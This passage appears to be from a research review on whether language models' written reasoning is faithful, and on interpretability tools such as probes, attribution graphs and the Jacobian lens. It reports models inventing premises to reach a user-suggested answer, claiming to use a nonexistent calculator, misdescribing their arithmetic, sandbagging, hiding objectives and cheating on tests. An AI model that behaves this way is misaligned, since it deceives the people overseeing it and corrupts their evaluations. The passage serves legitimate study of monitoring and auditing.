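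The experiment also doesn't justify calling the written reasoning "decorative". After the corrupted step, the model keeps writing and may write out the correct working again. Its recovery shows that the answer did not depend on the one step that Jia and Mu corrupted, but later steps may still have produced it. This matters especially for models trained to reason at length, which often check their work. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model of this type, went wrong in only 16.8 per cent of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, but if it recovered by catching the error in writing, it was using its written reasoning.

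A question can also be hard without needing many steps. Among the MMLU subjects, the rate ran from 7.5 per cent for high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent for "global facts", which mostly tests recall. A model that doesn't know a fact may well accept a confident false statement about it. In that case, the text affects the answer because the model is unsure, not because it needs the text to work out the problem.

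Evidence from larger models is thin. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) compared answers with and without reasoning on 100 school mathematics problems. Reasoning changed the answer in 54 per cent of responses from GPT-5.2 and 27 per cent of those from Claude Opus 4.5. But the figure for Claude rose to 89 per cent when Mehta drew five responses per problem, which should hardly change the average because the test scores each response separately. Both models also got only 78 per cent of the problems right, a lower score than Gemma-2-9B-IT's on the same benchmark. A fault in extracting the answers from the responses would explain both the rise and the low scores, so these numbers deserve little weight.

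### Which steps changed the outcome

A reader of a long chain of thought naturally looks for the moment when the model found the solution. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text gives that moment away. They stopped a response before each step and had the model finish it 50 times. Let $\hat p_t$ be the share of completions that reach the original answer when the model restarts just before step $t$. The importance of the step is then

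$$\hat A_t = \hat p_{t+1} - \hat p_t.$$

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that look equally promising but had different effects on the probability of its eventual answer. It first wrote that it had perhaps made an error in the problem setup, and the probability did not change. Later it wrote that its error was perhaps in the coordinates of point A. It had found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52 to 94 per cent, so the step's importance was 0.42.

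Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it very probably changed the outcome by more than 0.1. Only about 2 per cent of steps qualified for Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, with its long-reasoning mode off. They then had other models try to identify these steps from the text. Scores could range from 0 to 1, but even a perfect judge would have scored only about 0.5 to 0.6, because estimates from 50 completions are noisy. The best untrained judge scored roughly a ninth of the achievable maximum. Judges trained for the task reached about 0.3 on responses with wrong final answers and at most 0.1 on those with correct ones.

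The other 98 per cent of the text may still have contributed to the answer. Du and colleagues describe a model evaluating a logical expression piece by piece. Each piece may be indispensable, but its measured importance is zero if the model computes it correctly in all 50 completions. A solution built from many small gains can also fall below the threshold. The measure therefore picks out surprising steps, and how surprising a step is depends on what else the model might have written. The text doesn't show those alternatives, which probably explains some of the judges' failure.

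The same point undermines another conclusion that Du and colleagues draw. In long-reasoning mode, the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step rose from 24 to 61 per cent, and they infer that more problems were "effectively solved" before the response began. But the 50 completions from the first step include all the reasoning that the model goes on to write, so they could succeed because of that reasoning even if the model had not solved the problem beforehand.

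### Writing on after the answer is settled

Finding out when a model has its answer requires comparing what its text reveals with what it could already answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at successive points in chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They cut the text off and forced an answer, as Lanham and colleagues had. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's activations. Finally, they gave the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the model that wrote it had committed to an answer.

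On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers were often correct from the start, well before Gemini could identify an answer in the text. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had put more than 90 per cent on one option before the first word and stayed there throughout. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

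On GPQA-Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, the three methods started near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved at nearly the same pace. The difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's was 0.012, compared with 0.417 on MMLU. For GPT-OSS-120B, the difference was 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.435 on MMLU, so the gap was smaller on the harder questions but did not disappear.

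Part of the gap comes from how the study set up the comparison. The probe always gives its best guess, while Gemini was instructed to look for a commitment and could decline to answer. A text might make one option look very likely without committing to it. Checking can also be useful even when the model favours an answer early. In one question about Python, the probe initially favoured an answer that was right for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 per cent as the model went through the options. The reasoning then took into account that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to a different answer.

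Stopping the reasoning early gives a better idea of how much of the text the model needs. When Boppana and colleagues ended the reasoning on MMLU questions as soon as the probe reached 95 per cent confidence, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97 per cent of its accuracy and used 68 per cent fewer tokens. The omitted text mattered for a few questions, but a reader could not easily have told which ones from the trace.

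They also looked at passages where the text backtracks, reconsiders or announces a sudden insight, and concluded that these mostly reflect real uncertainty. Such passages made up 2.0 per cent of steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5 per cent in the rest. Because they still occur in the confident responses, a single "wait" in a chain of thought is weak evidence that the model was in doubt. The study found no consistent link between the timing of these passages and shifts in the probe's prediction.

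### Why long problems need written steps

Korbak argues that a transformer has to put hard reasoning into words because it has a fixed number of layers. This argument has a mathematical basis. One pass through the layers allows only a limited number of sequential steps, so a calculation that needs more has to go through the text.

Theorists have studied how written steps affect what idealised transformers can compute. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), known results tend to place transformers without a chain of thought inside a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when their gates can take majority votes and the circuits do not grow too fast with the input. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023)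 that a transformer that may write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that P is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters, and training may not find that setting.

Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups in a row, and a list gives 50 swaps. The first three, "swap 1 and 2", "swap 2 and 5" and "swap 3 and 5", move the ball to place 2, then 5, then 3. A network with 40 layers that tracks the ball through one swap per layer can follow only the first 40 swaps. If it writes down the ball's place after each swap, it needs only the last place and the next swap to produce each new token, and the list can be as long as the context allows. An experimenter who changed the place written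 after swap 20 would then expect the final answer to change too.

However, a network can take a shortcut by combining swaps into rules. The first two swaps together move whatever is in place 1 to place 5, place 2 to place 1 and place 5 to place 2. This rule doesn't depend on where the ball is, so the network can combine all the neighbouring pairs at the same time. Fifty swaps become 25 rules, then 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally one, after six rounds. The model's forty layers leave plenty of room for six rounds, so 50 swaps alone don't force it to write anything. It may write out the steps because it hasn't learned the shortcut.

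The shortcut works because a rule for five places is small. A program with 40 bits of memory has about a trillion possible states, and describing the combined effect of two of its steps may require a table with a row for each state. No comparable shortcut is known for problems like that, and the argument that the model must write down its intermediate results is much stronger there.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the argument into a number that researchers can compute for a given architecture. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate step such as written text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximation for a standard transformer with $L$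 layers, activation lists of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens:

$$D \approx L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17).$$

With 60 layers, $d = 4{,}096$ and $S = 131{,}072$, this gives $60 \times (48 + 17 + 17) = 4{,}920$. Most of these operations are additions inside matrix multiplications, so the model can do far fewer than 4,920 steps of reasoning without writing anything down. The number is useful as an upper bound and for comparing architectures. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60 to it, whereas each written token starts another pass, so a chain of 10,000 tokens permits a sequential computation up to 10,000 times as long. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model reasoning in text with a depth above 17,000, and little growth over recent years. An architecture that carried activations instead of text from one pass to the next would not be subject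 to this limit.

### When a clue takes work to use

If hard problems need written steps, it should be hard for a model to hide an influence that it can use only by working through it. METR tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by giving models clues to questions that they could not otherwise answer. In a typical cue test, the hint simply states an answer and following it takes no work, but METR focused on clues that a model needed a chain of thought to use. The chain of thought then almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using the clue, according to METR's *june august 2025 progress report* (2025).

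METR recommends treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad for memory and planning rather than as the model's account of its own thinking. On this view, the result can be consistent with the low acknowledgement rates in cue tests, because a model can use a professor's opinion without writing it down but has to write out the working for a complicated clue. The result is reassuring about elaborate plans, such as a multistep attempt to sabotage a codebase. It is less reassuring about decisions a model can make without writing out any working, and larger models can make more of these.

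### Working that leaves out the motive or means something else

The necessity argument applies to long calculations, but a motive can affect an answer without one. Suppose a model compares two suppliers over several hundred invoices and has acquired a preference for one of them. It may well have to write down the subtotals, but the preference need only affect a few judgements about which disputed invoices to count, and the model can easily make each of those in a single pass. The model would really use every subtotal, and changing one would change the answer, but the text would not mention the preference. Zaman and Srivastava found this pattern when unmentioned hints acted through the written reasoning.

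A model's answer can also depend on written reasoning whose words don't have their usual meaning. A model tracking the ball needs five distinct symbols, and "Monday" to "Friday" would work as well as "place 1" to "place 5". Du and colleagues cite a proposal by Levy and colleagues to treat a chain of thought as "externalized computational state", meaning stored intermediate results that later computation uses. Cutting the text or inserting errors would show that the answer depended on the weekdays, but not what they stood for. Rewording the text might not reveal the code either, because a good paraphrase would keep "Tuesday".

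Pretraining gives us a reason to expect words to keep their ordinary meanings, because it rewards a model for predicting human text, and using words as people do helps with that. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues, quoted by Sheffield and colleagues, add the condition that training exert little pressure in any other direction. Reinforcement learning on final answers rewards whatever text leads to the right answer, whether or not anyone can read it.

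Sheffield and colleagues count a chain of thought as an interpretable step even if it becomes garbled during ordinary training, because they want a measure that developers can calculate before training begins. Serial depth therefore does not detect a loss of meaning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) shows how much the measure depends on which steps count as interpretable. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that refines a block of text over repeated passes instead of writing one token after another. If the intermediate states between passes count as interpretable, the upper bound on its serial depth is 23,571, about 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary model. If they don't, the upper bound is 608,016, nearly 29 times that of the ordinary model.

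## What can be seen by looking inside the model

A developer who has a model's parameters can record every activation, meaning every number the model computes while answering a question, then change any of them and rerun the rest of the calculation. If a model has started writing "Tuesday" for the second cup, or favours one supplier without mentioning it, the activations responsible are somewhere in the record. They are hard to find because a network with 60 layers that passes 4,096 numbers from each layer to the next produces about 250,000 of these numbers for every token, and none of them has a label.

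### Information that is present and information that is used

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's answer, say the Rhine, is already determined before it writes anything. She asks the model thousands of questions about pairs of rivers and records the activations $h$ at the end of each question. She then fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive when the model goes on to name the first river and negative when it names the second. If the formula also works on questions she didn't use for fitting, the activations contain information about the coming answer that a weighted sum can extract. Boppana and colleagues used a probe this way to predict DeepSeek-R1's answers before its first word.

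Finding information in the activations with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. The same activations may reveal which language the question was in, and the comparison of the rivers may not depend on that. The probe may also have picked up something that merely correlates with the answer, such as which river is better known.

Activation patching tests whether a model's answer depends on particular activations. A researcher runs the model on a question about the Rhine and the Elbe, and on another about the Rhine and the Danube. She copies the activations at one layer and position from the Danube run into the Elbe run and lets the later layers finish. If the model now answers "the Danube", its answer depends on something she copied. But she copied everything that differed between the two runs at that point, including the spelling of the river's name and the sea it flows into, so she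 knows where something matters but not what it is. If the answer stays the same, the activations may still have mattered, because the model may have computed the same thing by another path. Patching can also push a network into a state it never reaches by itself. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute over whether such interventions activate "dormant pathways" and so give a false picture of how the model normally works.

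*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic, shows that a model's activations can contain information that the model does not use for the task at hand. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages, one of them in Spanish, and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched language partway through. They could read the name of the language from the activations about equally often in all four tasks. When they replaced the direction in the activations that stands for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone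 had inserted a French sentence.

The model needed to know the language to continue in Spanish, so it must have taken that information from somewhere else in its activations. A probe can find an accurate copy of a fact that the model doesn't use for the task at hand. The experiment used only eight passages, but the answers to the first two kinds of question followed the swap on essentially every trial.

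### Features and the graphs built from them

With a probe, the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a dictionary of candidates. Single neurons make poor candidates because most respond to several unrelated things, presumably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. The autoencoder tries to rebuild each list of activations $h$ from a few entries $d_i$ in a very large dictionary. Its training lowers

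$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_i a_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|,$$

where the first term is the error in the rebuilt list and the second pushes most of the coefficients $a_i$ to zero. Researchers call the entries features, and name each one by reading the passages on which it is most active.

These names are guesses, and the dictionary may not divide things up as a person would. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to study twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Very specific features can also keep a general feature from activating on the cases they cover. A feature for American cities, for example, may be active for every city except New York and Los Angeles, so a monitor that relied on it would miss the two largest.

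In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers trained to recognise harmful requests did worse when built on sparse-autoencoder features than when built as ordinary linear probes, if the kinds of request were not in the training data. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result counts against using them to detect something researchers can already name and label, but has less bearing on using them to search for things nobody thought to look for.

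An attribution graph is an attempt to trace how features lead to one another and finally to a single output. Ameisen and colleagues build it with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate a calculation inside the network instead of rebuilding the activations. Besides attention, every layer of a transformer has a part that processes each position separately. The transcoder stands in for this part, and the result is a "replacement model" made of features that people can try to interpret. For a given prompt, the influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

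$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The influences arriving at a feature add up to its total input. The full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep about a tenth of the features and other nodes, at the cost of about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin, although the prompt never mentions Texas. It also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model apparently used two-step inference and direct recall at the same time.

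The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Claude and activated California features that they had found with a prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". Together, the graph and the experiment support the claim that an unwritten "Texas" was one of the causes of Claude's original answer to this one prompt.

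### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers without writing out the steps. Given 36 + 59, the model used two parallel paths. In one, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, which handled only the last digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92, so the estimate from the first path can be off by a few units without changing the answer.

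The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found that the model had used the same features as before.

The model's explanation includes carrying the 1, a step of which the graph shows no sign, and omits the estimate that took its place. Zaman and Srivastava defend unfaithful-looking explanations on the grounds that a short account must leave things out, but that doesn't account for the added step. The explanation is partly right, since both methods begin by combining 6 and 9, but it describes the method taught in schools. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this is because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process that didn't need to match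 them.

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active when the model reads citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 came out in 1995, 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded, so predicting the date involves adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does what its name suggests, but it doesn't show which of the two accounts of addition is right, because someone who carries the 1 also starts with the last digits. The case against carrying rests on the approximate path, which the school method would not need, and on the absence of anything in the graph that looks like a carried digit. The second reason is weaker because the graph doesn't show everything.

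None of this applies to a model that writes out its working first. Once a carried 1 is in the text, later tokens can depend on it, so the model may actually use the school method.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Another of their cases concerns reasoning written before the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to solve a problem involving the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. The user said he had worked the problem by hand and got 4. In its chain of thought, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and arrived at 4. The graph shows that the 0.8 came from a feature for dividing 4 by 5, which was activated by features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5.

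The model had invented a premise to reach an answer someone else had suggested, like the model that gave the Elbe a false length so that it could answer yes. Editing the 0.8 could have shown only that the model's answer depended on it. The graph shows that the 0.8 also depended on the suggested answer.

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in turn, and the model moved away from 0.8 as expected from the graph. When they changed the answer that the user suggested, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new one. In a comparison problem, where the model needed the square root of 0.64, it computed the root of 64 correctly whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing. The contrast between the two problems supports much of the argument without requiring access to the activations, and the graph adds the steps by which the model reached 0.8.

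When the prompt didn't suggest an answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no calculation, and the researchers concluded that the model was guessing, though they allow that it may have done some computation they couldn't see. They had also chosen these prompts with a clear idea of what they would find. Finding an unsuspected motive would be harder, and audits of models with a deliberately planted motive test that ability better.

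### What a replacement model leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases show that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes reasons backwards or misdescribes its arithmetic, but they can't show how often, because the researchers chose them from that quarter for their interesting results.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely a replacement model matches the original, a small test model with 18 layers. To exclude trivial cases, they chose prompts on which the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Their largest replacement model predicted the same token on half of these prompts.

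To study a particular prompt, the researchers added back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, as "error nodes". This guarantees that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the mechanism is right. A better test is whether altering activations has the same effect in the original model and the transcoder-based one. One layer after a change, the effects pointed in broadly the same direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. Individual connections in the graph were fairly accurate. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model.

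An error node can affect other nodes, but the graph cannot show what produced it. When one prompt asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. The model refused, but the graph could not show how it had recognised what the user wanted. The graphs also show only active features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless something it knows about suppresses them, so explaining why it made up an answer may require explaining why one of these features was inactive.

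The method's most awkward omission is attention. It takes as given which earlier positions the model draws on and doesn't explain why the model draws on them. When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph attributes the answer "(B)" to a feature for text that follows a "(b)". It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Nearly all the cue tests described earlier used multiple-choice questions, so the method is weakest on the format that produced most of the evidence about unfaithfulness. In the cosine example, too, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to the user's suggestion.

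### Several explanations for one network

Better tools might fill these gaps. Méloux and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that more than one explanation can pass every test. They trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and answer 1 if either holds. The two methods give the same answers but compute different intermediate values.

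The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to examine every circuit. A circuit here is any subset of neurons and connections that leads from the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network deleted. For each circuit, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

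Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

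A transformer trained on trillions of tokens could have more or fewer competing explanations than these small networks. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so it places few constraints on an explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four, and a language model learns far more than four tasks. But it also has far more parts that could form a circuit. Their criterion for a circuit is also rather permissive, because a circuit qualifies if it works once everything else is removed, even if other parts were active in the intact network. Méloux and colleagues mention requiring those other parts to be inactive as one way to reduce the number of explanations. Choosing the smallest circuit was not enough to identify a single one in their experiments.

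A related problem arises when researchers look for an algorithm in a network without requiring it to occupy particular neurons. They use a reversible function $\phi$ to translate the activations $h$ into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold a variable of the algorithm. They replace those coordinates with their values from another input, translate back with $\phi^{-1}$ and let the network continue. The intervention counts as a success if the network's output changes as the algorithm's output would if the variable were replaced in the same way.

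*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if $\phi$ may be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm perfectly. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated $\phi$ can then recover the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variable from it, so researchers end up attributing to the network a computation that $\phi$ did.

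Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with language models whose parameters were still random. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom were leaving, and Tom gave the keys to", where the answer is the other person, Anna. A model with random parameters can't do this, yet their translation succeeded 100 per cent of the time. Restricting $\phi$ to linear functions, which can only rotate, stretch and mix the coordinates, prevents such false matches. Most interpretability research makes this restriction, including the probes and dictionaries described above. But they cite growing evidence that models store some information in ways no linear function can isolate. Linear tools may therefore miss some of what a model stores, while more flexible ones may find things that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues also found that as training went on, a simpler $\phi$ was enough for a perfect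 match, so the simplicity of the translation does indicate something about what the network has learned.

Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation might not have to be unique so long as it helps people predict or control the model. Lindsey and colleagues offer some evidence that their explanations do this. They named and grouped their features before measuring the effect of changing them, so they could not have fitted the explanation to the results. In one experiment, they activated features that seemed to represent the rhyme word a model was planning, before the second line of 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended the line with the corresponding word 70 per cent of the time. A false account of rhyming would be unlikely to do so well. However, some experiments needed unnaturally strong interventions. Making the model give a synonym instead of an antonym took six times the ordinary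 activation, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

"Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, and each rival account gives the right answer for all of them, so the accounts can't disagree about a new input. A language model constantly receives new inputs, and two accounts that agree about Dallas and Oakland may disagree about an untried prompt. A successful intervention therefore supports an explanation only for prompts reasonably like those tested.

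### What a model could report about itself

The addition example raises the question of whether the model could have described its method correctly if it had learned to try. Gurnee and colleagues approached this by looking for the parts of a model's activations that it can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer at that position or a later one, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

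$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time across 50 prompts of this type.

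The researchers then split the model's representation of a concept into a part that the lens's word directions could express and a remainder. The expressible part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They tried to change its choice by swapping one part or the other with that of a different item, at equal strength. Swapping the expressible part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. The 5 per cent fell to zero when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the expressible part at later layers.

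The lens is built from effects on output words, so some connection with speech was inevitable, but the size of the difference was not. It suggests that a model's reports draw on a small part of what it computes. For example, when Claude continued a passage, it broke the lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered "46", and numbers did appear. Swapping the representations of numbers in the forties for those in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but did not affect the line breaks. So the representation behind the model's stated line length was not the one that controlled its line breaks.

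If the addition features behave similarly, the model would have had little to base its explanation on except its answer and the explanations it had read. This is a conjecture, because breaking lines and adding numbers are different tasks. In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, started its reply with a claim to have detected one, and inserted the direction for "lightning" into its activations. The model usually named the inserted concept. This is evidence that a model's report can depend on its internal state, but to explain its addition, the model would have to describe a process rather than name a concept.

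In the "spider" example, the model left out a concept it could have put into words. If a professor's opinion influences the model through the same kind of representation, the model is able to mention that opinion, and training might lead it to do so.

The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The work also comes from the company that makes the models. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) provide some outside scrutiny. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and the team revised its report partly in response. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.

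They also removed the ten most active word directions at each position, across a range of layers. The model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it almost entirely lost the ability to answer questions like the one about the spider. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this to mean that the written steps held the intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

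## Tests in which the true cause is known in advance

The only evidence against Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it had carried the 1 was the researchers' own graph, which might have missed something. Researchers don't know the true cause of an ordinary model's conclusion, so they have no answer to check an explanation against. One way around this is to plant a cause, either by training a model to have a particular objective or habit or by altering its activations directly. Researchers then test whether people or tools without the answer can recover it. Models with a planted trait are called model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Cue tests also plant a cause, but they put it in the prompt, where anyone can read it.

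### Auditing games

In an early test of this kind, Marks and colleagues (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025) trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores responses during reinforcement learning, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026). One successful method was to inspect which sparse-autoencoder features were active (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, *The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026). Marks and colleagues also introduced the technique of having a model write the user's next message instead of its own, which may reveal information it has learned to withhold as the assistant.

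This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single model that had a hidden objective. The game included no models without one, so it could not measure how often teams would report a hidden objective that wasn't there.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared two models that sandbagged and three harmless ones, and a blue team had to work out which were which. A model sandbags when it conceals its abilities, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. To win, the blue team had to give each sandbagger at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging, and each harmless model no more than 50 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which led the work, describes it as an evaluation of ten detection methods.

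The blue team lost, classifying only one of the five models correctly in 160 person-hours. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. In a second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it caught the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, one fewer than if it had labeled them all harmless.

Transcripts and prompting misled the blue team most, because the harmless models had odd habits that looked suspicious. Probes that read signs of deception from the activations were better. They correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tasks but also raised false alarms, and the blue team had trouble deciding when to trust them. Training worked best. A single correct example from the test restored every sandbagger to full performance. Training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement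 did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to measure a model's true ability may not need that proof.

Taylor and colleagues tried some of the ten methods, including sparse autoencoders, only after the answers were revealed. They rightly don't count those later successes as evidence that the blue team could have won. The study also used only one blue team, and the red team built both sandbaggers from the same base model.

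### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

A human team can't repeat a test once it knows the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the team with an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or inventing citations about AI safety. Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in how the researchers instilled it and how they trained the model not to confess. The agent investigates a model, submits ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them matches. This standard is lenient, and because every model has a planted behaviour, the success rates don't measure false alarms.

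With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It had the target continue raw text, outside the chat format, from varied openings supplied by another model. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than the best prompting tools. One that steered the target's activations towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 per cent, because the target then often admitted to faults it didn't have and the agent pursued them.

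Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models had learned it from documents describing it, and others from sample conversations that displayed it. Averaged across the tools, success was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The text-continuation tool reached 86.6 per cent on the easiest group, probably in part because a model that has just been trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour tends to produce more of them. Recovering training data in this way would not help much with a habit that no document described.

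Even when the agents had the evidence, they did not always reach the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap between having evidence and drawing the right conclusion may narrow as agents become more capable.

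### How a planted habit differs from an acquired one

These success rates carry over to ordinary models only if habits that arise in ordinary training are about as easy to find as planted ones. To see how much the method of planting matters, Szablewski and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters to have one of three harmless quirks: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training until the versions displayed it about equally often, so that a tool could not do better on one version simply because the quirk showed up more.

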